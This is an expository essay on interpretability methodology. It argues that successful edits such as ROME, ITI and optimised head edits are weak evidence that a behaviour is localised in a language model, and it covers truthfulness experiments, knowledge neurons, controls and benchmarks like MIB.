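Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the procedure behind many such claims. A researcher uses a heuristic such as causal tracing to pick a candidate place, records the model's internal vectors there, edits them, and checks whether the behavior changes as expected. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

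1. A heuristic points to place L as responsible for behavior B.
2. An edit at L changes B in the expected way.
3. An edit at L would probably not change B in this way if L were not responsible for B.
4. Therefore, B is located at L.

Papers usually support the second premise with experiments and leave the third unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends that researchers ask how likely their method is to show that a hypothesized mechanism is absent when it is. A method that would give a positive result whether or not the mechanism is present can't support the hypothesis.

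A successful edit is weaker evidence that a layer holds a fact when edits also often succeed at layers that don't. As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher gives a layer a 50% chance of holding a fact, and edits succeed 99% of the time at layers that hold the fact and 5% of the time at layers that don't. A successful edit then raises the probability that the layer holds the fact to about 95%. If edits instead succeed 96% of the time at layers that don't hold the fact, a successful edit raises it only to about 51%.

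ROME in GPT-J looks much more like the second case, since its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tried except the last. Facts might be unusual in this respect. Wang and Veitch tested the argument on a different behavior, using a different heuristic and kind of edit.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

They started with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an earlier method that makes a model's answers more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions. It has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The questions were from TruthfulQA, which has 817 that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question has on average about three truthful answers and four false ones.

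To locate truthfulness, ITI trains a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average output on truthful ones. While the model writes an answer, ITI multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the head's output at every step.

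Wang and Veitch scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two averages, because a model can avoid false statements by giving uninformative answers. ITI scored much better on the 16 selected heads than on 16 randomly drawn sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6×10⁻⁸). Intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

ITI offers stronger evidence than most papers because it includes a control at random heads. But Wang and Veitch point out that the comparison is flawed because ITI uses the same statistics to choose the heads and to build the vectors it adds. If a head's output barely differs between truthful and false answers, the probe is inaccurate and the vector is mostly noise. ITI might therefore fail at random heads because it adds poor vectors there, even if other vectors would work.

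### Finding the best edit at a given place

A fairer comparison uses the best possible edit at each place. To find it, Wang and Veitch turned the questions into pairs of one truthful answer and one false answer, about 6,560 of them for training, and used an objective called IPO, which developers normally use to train models on human preferences. For each pair, let

gain = log [ (P(truthful) / P₀(truthful)) / (P(false) / P₀(false)) ]

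where P₀ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and P is the probability after the edit. Training minimizes the sum over all pairs of

(gain − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is a setting between 0.1 and 0.5. (The paper's formula has "argmax" in front of the squares, which must be a slip.) If an edit doubles the probability of the truthful answer and halves that of the false one, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so this edit slightly overshoots. Having a finite target keeps the edit from pushing the probabilities as far as it can, which would probably damage the model's answers in other ways.

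The edit itself has to stay at the chosen heads. In each layer, a matrix W turns the outputs of the 32 heads, joined into one long vector o, into what the attention adds to the residual stream. Wang and Veitch added a rank-one change to W, of the form W b aᵀ, so the layer adds

(W + W b aᵀ) o = W (o + (a·o) b)

The right-hand side shows that changing the weights this way has the same effect as adding the vector b, scaled by the input-dependent number a·o, to the heads' outputs. Since b has a separate block of 128 numbers for each head, setting every block except head 7's to zero restricts the edit to that head's output. Training then finds the best a and b within this limit.

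ROME's update also has rank one, but a formula supplies the vector in the place of a, whereas here training finds both vectors.

As described, the procedure limits only b. The strength a·o can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head may read from the others. The edits are therefore somewhat less local than the number of heads suggests, though what they add to the model still passes through the chosen heads.

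### Random heads did as well

Wang and Veitch first trained the change at all heads in all layers. This gave a nearly perfect balance of truthful and informative answers, far better than ITI did, and they treated it as the best possible result. They call it aligning the full model, but it is a rank-one change to one matrix per layer, so a larger change might do better.

| Heads edited | ITI's vectors | Optimized edits |
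|---|---|---|
| 16 selected by probes | Clearly better than random heads | About as good as editing all heads |
| 16 random | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the selected heads |
| One random head, 24 tried | Not reported | 5 as good as editing all heads |

The random sets of 16 heads were the same ones that had failed with ITI's vectors. None of the five single heads that succeeded had an accurate probe.

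If the 24 single heads are representative, editing any one of roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could control truthfulness as well as changing the whole model, though the true number could be quite different because the sample is so small. A successful edit at any one of these heads would look like excellent evidence that the model handles truthfulness there, but they can't all be the one place where it does.

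The other 19 heads did not match the full change, so the choice of head to edit matters. But the probes did not identify the heads where editing works well.

The probe-selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, though a smaller one than with ITI's vectors. These scores compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probe-selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it says, but they caution that the result isn't rigorous evidence even for that. A model can assign a truthful answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something else, because both may be improbable. It's also possible that the probes simply favor heads that respond to the fixed answers used to train the probes.

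One of Wang and Veitch's claims is that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", but successful edits to random heads don't show where the unedited model processes truthfulness. A strong enough optimizer might succeed almost anywhere, and the unedited model might still handle truthfulness in the 16 selected heads.

The argument from a successful edit still fails despite this objection. If the optimizer works nearly everywhere, we learn almost nothing about the selected heads from its success there. ROME has the same problem because it also searches for a vector that works.

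One could respond by going back to weaker edits, which at least distinguish between locations. ITI's vectors did in this experiment, but perhaps only because ITI built them from the same data as the probes. A better test would give every head an optimized vector of the same limited length. It would be evidence that the selected heads matter if they needed much shorter vectors than random heads.

The experiment covers one model, one behavior and one heuristic, but Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits can't by themselves provide evidence for location, whatever the behavior. A single counterexample is enough to show that the argument is invalid without its third premise, but not how often that premise is false. Some behaviors may be editable at only a few places in a model.

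### Grammar in "knowledge neurons"

Even when an edit depends on a particular place, researchers may be wrong about what they have located. Based on the key-value picture of MLPs, Damai Dai's group proposed in 2022 that a given fact is held by a few neurons, typically two to five. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same methods would also "locate" things that nobody would call facts.

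They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They looked for neurons that determine whether the model chooses "this" or "that" rather than "these" or "those", using the search method of Dai's group, which scores neurons by their gradients. In BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, they found one neuron for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron turned up for all the noun pairs with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron turned up for 93% of the noun pairs with "this" and 75% of the noun pairs with "that".

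Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which the search hadn't used. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to which words tend to occur together rather than to a rule of grammar.

By their measures, grammar was as strongly localized as facts, and in the same top layers of the model. But switching the neurons off rarely changed which word the model preferred. In the four sets of sentences with reported results, the largest drop in correct choices was from 100% to 94.8%. So a neuron can respond very reliably to a feature that the model can mostly express without that neuron.

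Niu and colleagues also repeated the causal traces. For grammar, the familiar pattern of an early site at the subject and a late site at the end of the prompt disappeared, and many individual facts didn't show it either. They then gave ROME two new tests:

- Symmetry: after an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also agree that Rome is the capital of Canada when the sentence starts with "Rome".
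- Synonyms: after an edit that sends people with a toothache to a lawyer, the model should send people with tooth pain there too.

ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B worked on the original prompt 96% to 100% of the time, but they did much worse on both new tests. In the examples shown, "tooth pain" still led to a dentist and "Rome is the capital of" still led to Italy.

The synonym result is better evidence than the symmetry result. Rome is also the capital of Italy, and the edit doesn't change that, so "Italy" is a reasonable answer even if the edit fully succeeded. Both failures also follow from ROME's design, in which the key depends on the wording of the subject's name. They show that the edit changed an association between particular words, but not how the unedited model represented the fact.

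Niu and colleagues infer that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge", since they require a model that knows a fact to also draw its obvious consequences. A claim about location should name what the researcher tested. For example, "these neurons affect the choice between *this* and *these*" is a safer claim than "these neurons store grammatical number".

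They agree with Hase and colleagues about the traces but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not always help people change its behavior. They think the problem is that researchers currently study only MLPs, and that tracing the whole path of a decision, including attention, would lead to better control. Their paper doesn't test this.

### Four claims about a place

"The behavior is located here" can mean at least four different things. Each needs its own test, with a control that could prove the claim wrong.

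| Claim about a place | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It carries the information | Read the answer from the vectors there, for example with a probe | The same reading at other places and with other wordings |
| The behavior needs it | Remove it and see whether the behavior breaks | Remove random parts of the same size |
| Changing it is enough to change the behavior | Patch, steer or edit it | Equally well-optimized edits at random places, tested on rewordings |
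| It is the best place to change the behavior | Compare edits at many places | One fixed place for every case |

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, warns that probes detect correlations and that a network may not use the information a probe finds. It recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the vectors at some layer, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. This distinction matters especially in the residual stream, where a probe can read what any earlier layer added.

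*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests, with a good control, whether a model needs a particular direction in its internal vectors to give an unwanted type of response. The researchers had already found that the direction could produce such responses. They removed it at all 80 layers, since later layers could otherwise write it back in, and then did the same with a random direction. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the unwanted responses, though 9 survived in one half of the data and 5 in the other. The control is convincing because removing the random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, yet the behavior remained. But the fitted direction runs through the whole network, so the result doesn't tie the behavior to one layer.

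Editing a location can change a behavior even if the behavior doesn't need that location. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching any single part of a model can flip a decision, even though removing any single part never does. In a simple invented example, a model answers "Paris" if a score is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. Two parts each contribute −0.5, so the total is −1 and the model answers "Rome". The table shows what happens when a researcher intervenes on one of the parts.

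| Intervention on one part | That part | Other part | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Rome |
| Remove it | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Rome |
| Patch in its value from a "Paris" prompt | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Paris |

Each part looks decisive when patched and irrelevant when removed. Both results are correct, because the effect of removing a part depends on what it currently contributes, while the effect of patching it depends on how much its contribution differs between the two prompts.

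Success with one kind of change at a site doesn't guarantee success with another. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports a test with pass criteria fixed in advance. The model suppressed a behavior at one site, and transplanting vectors there was enough to reproduce the suppression. An intervention meant to release the behavior failed in two ways. The detector meant to switch the intervention on gave inverted results on unfamiliar inputs, and adding a fixed direction left the result more than three times above the threshold for success. The evidence comes from one author and one system, but it is a clear case in which locating a behavior didn't make it possible to control it.

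A single successful edit can't show that a location is the best place to edit, because that requires comparing it with other locations. One suitable control is to edit random layers, as Datta and colleagues did. Editing the same layer for every fact is a harder control to beat.

A similar problem arises in steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations without changing its weights. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested what predicts where steering will work, using 3,000 questions and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each question, they constructed several directions at two layers. They counted an effect only if it was larger than 95% of those from random directions, and they checked for damage to related answers and general abilities. At layer 7, the best kind of direction had an effect without damage in only 12.3% of cases, compared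 with 8.9% for random directions.

The response to a push of strength 0.1 was the best predictor of what happened at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. Features that describe how well a direction separates right answers from wrong ones added little to the predictions. This resembles the 2023 result for ROME, where measuring a small part of the outcome was also more useful than a static map. It isn't very surprising, though, that the effect of a weak push predicts the effect of a stronger push in the same direction.

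### Benchmarks and standards

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to make such tests routine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that researchers in the field regrettably often mistake hypotheses for conclusions. It lists ways to check an explanation, such as predicting what an intervention will do, explaining unusual failures, replacing part of a network with a handmade version, and testing the method on a network whose workings are known.

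The review's list also includes using the explanation to reach a practical goal, with fair comparisons to other methods. If practical success alone were enough, ROME's success would count as support for the key-value picture of facts. The comparison requirement means a researcher would also have to show that editing the located layer works better than the alternatives, and the evidence does not show this.

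The most developed benchmark is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which has four tasks: picking the right name in a sentence, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. David Bau co-wrote both the ROME and MIB papers.

One part of MIB tests methods that find circuits, meaning the subset of a model's components and connections that does a task. To score a circuit, MIB replaces everything outside it with values from a different input and measures how much of the model's behavior remains:

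faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 for nothing and 3.3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8. The formula has the same form as the tracing effect, but it tests many components together and, instead of noise, uses values the model produces on other inputs.

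Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and average its distance from 1, with lower scores being better. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, and the best method for each task and model scored between 0.00 and 0.18. The team also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether a method finds it, which isn't possible with ordinary language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81 at finding the circuit's connections, and random scoring got 0.44.

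Testing every connection separately by exact patching did not always give the best circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. The original causal traces had a related problem, because the joint effect of a ten-layer window was larger than the sum of its layers' separate effects.

The other part of MIB tests claims that some part of a vector represents a particular variable. For the sum 17 + 25, a model might compute a "carry the one" variable. A researcher replaces the part of the vector that supposedly holds this variable with the same part from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. This test is harder to pass by accident than one that only checks whether the answer changes, because the model has to give one particular wrong answer.

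In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, methods that learned a nonlinear transformation of the vectors did substantially better on this part. The objection about strong optimizers also applies here, because a more flexible transformation can fit more hypotheses. Its success at one place is therefore weaker evidence unless it fails at others.

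None of MIB's tasks involves recalling a fact about a named subject or changing weights, so a method could do well on the benchmark and still be no help in choosing which layer to edit.

Other proposals concern what authors should write. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
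2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions it needs.
4. Test at least one of them, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption is false.

One assumption in patching experiments would be that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, a possibility that Makelov and colleagues raised for ROME.

Lin and Liu found no section on assumptions in any of ten papers they checked, and in five of those papers the authors treated a score such as faithfulness as enough support for a causal claim. In a second check of 30 papers, coders also found no such section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. Both samples are small and hand-picked. The proposal makes sense without them, since authors would be writing down a premise that their argument already uses.

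*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), a study of models that write code, requires every localization claim to pass a comparison with random sets of components of the same size.

### "GPT-J stores this fact at layer 6"

Suppose a researcher makes this claim about the Space Needle and Seattle after a successful ROME edit at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. (The numbering here starts at 1.)

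The vector at layer 6 plausibly carries "Seattle". In the averaged traces of GPT-J, information about the answer builds up at the last subject token between about layers 4 and 9. To check this particular fact, the researcher could convert the vector at "le" into likely words, or copy it into an unrelated prompt and see whether "Seattle" comes out. A probe wouldn't work here because it needs many examples and would test landmarks in general. The researcher should also check that the result holds for several wordings of the prompt, and compare it with the vectors at neighboring layers, which would probably contain "Seattle" too.

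We don't know whether GPT-J needs layer 6 for this fact. The researcher could replace the MLP's output at "le" with its average over other subjects and see whether "Seattle" becomes unlikely, then repeat the test at every other layer and with other facts. If removing layer 6's MLP output also lowers the probability of the right answer about the Eiffel Tower, the layer does something general, such as helping to recognize names. Hase and colleagues removed MLP outputs in GPT-J, but five layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, which suggests that one layer seldom matters much on its own, though removal and restoration can produce different results.

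The edit shows that changing layer 6 is enough to make GPT-J name another city. The control makes this result much less informative about location, since ROME can do the same at layer 5, 13 or 21. Paraphrases distinguish the layers a little better, because early edits carry over to them and late edits often don't. But this difference reflects how later layers use the new vector and doesn't depend on the old fact.

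Layer 6 is a good place to edit on average, with a rewrite score of 99%. In the 2023 regression, the layer alone predicted the score about as well as the layer and the trace together, so any method of choosing a layer should be compared with editing every fact at layer 6 without tracing. To show that layer 6 is best for the Space Needle fact, the researcher would need to edit that fact at every layer, preferably with several random starting points and a limit on the size of the change, and find that layer 6 does clearly better on both the original prompt and paraphrases.

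None of these results would fully establish that the fact is stored at layer 6, because storage is a claim about which weights training changed. Researchers can be sure which weights changed only when they control the training. They could teach a model some new facts by updating only the MLP at layer 6 and others by updating only the one at layer 12, then run all the tests on both groups without using that information. If the tests identified the right layer for each group, a positive result for the Space Needle would be much stronger evidence of where that fact is stored. If they identified the same middle layers for both groups, they would be measuring something about the model's structure that has little to do with where it learned a fact.
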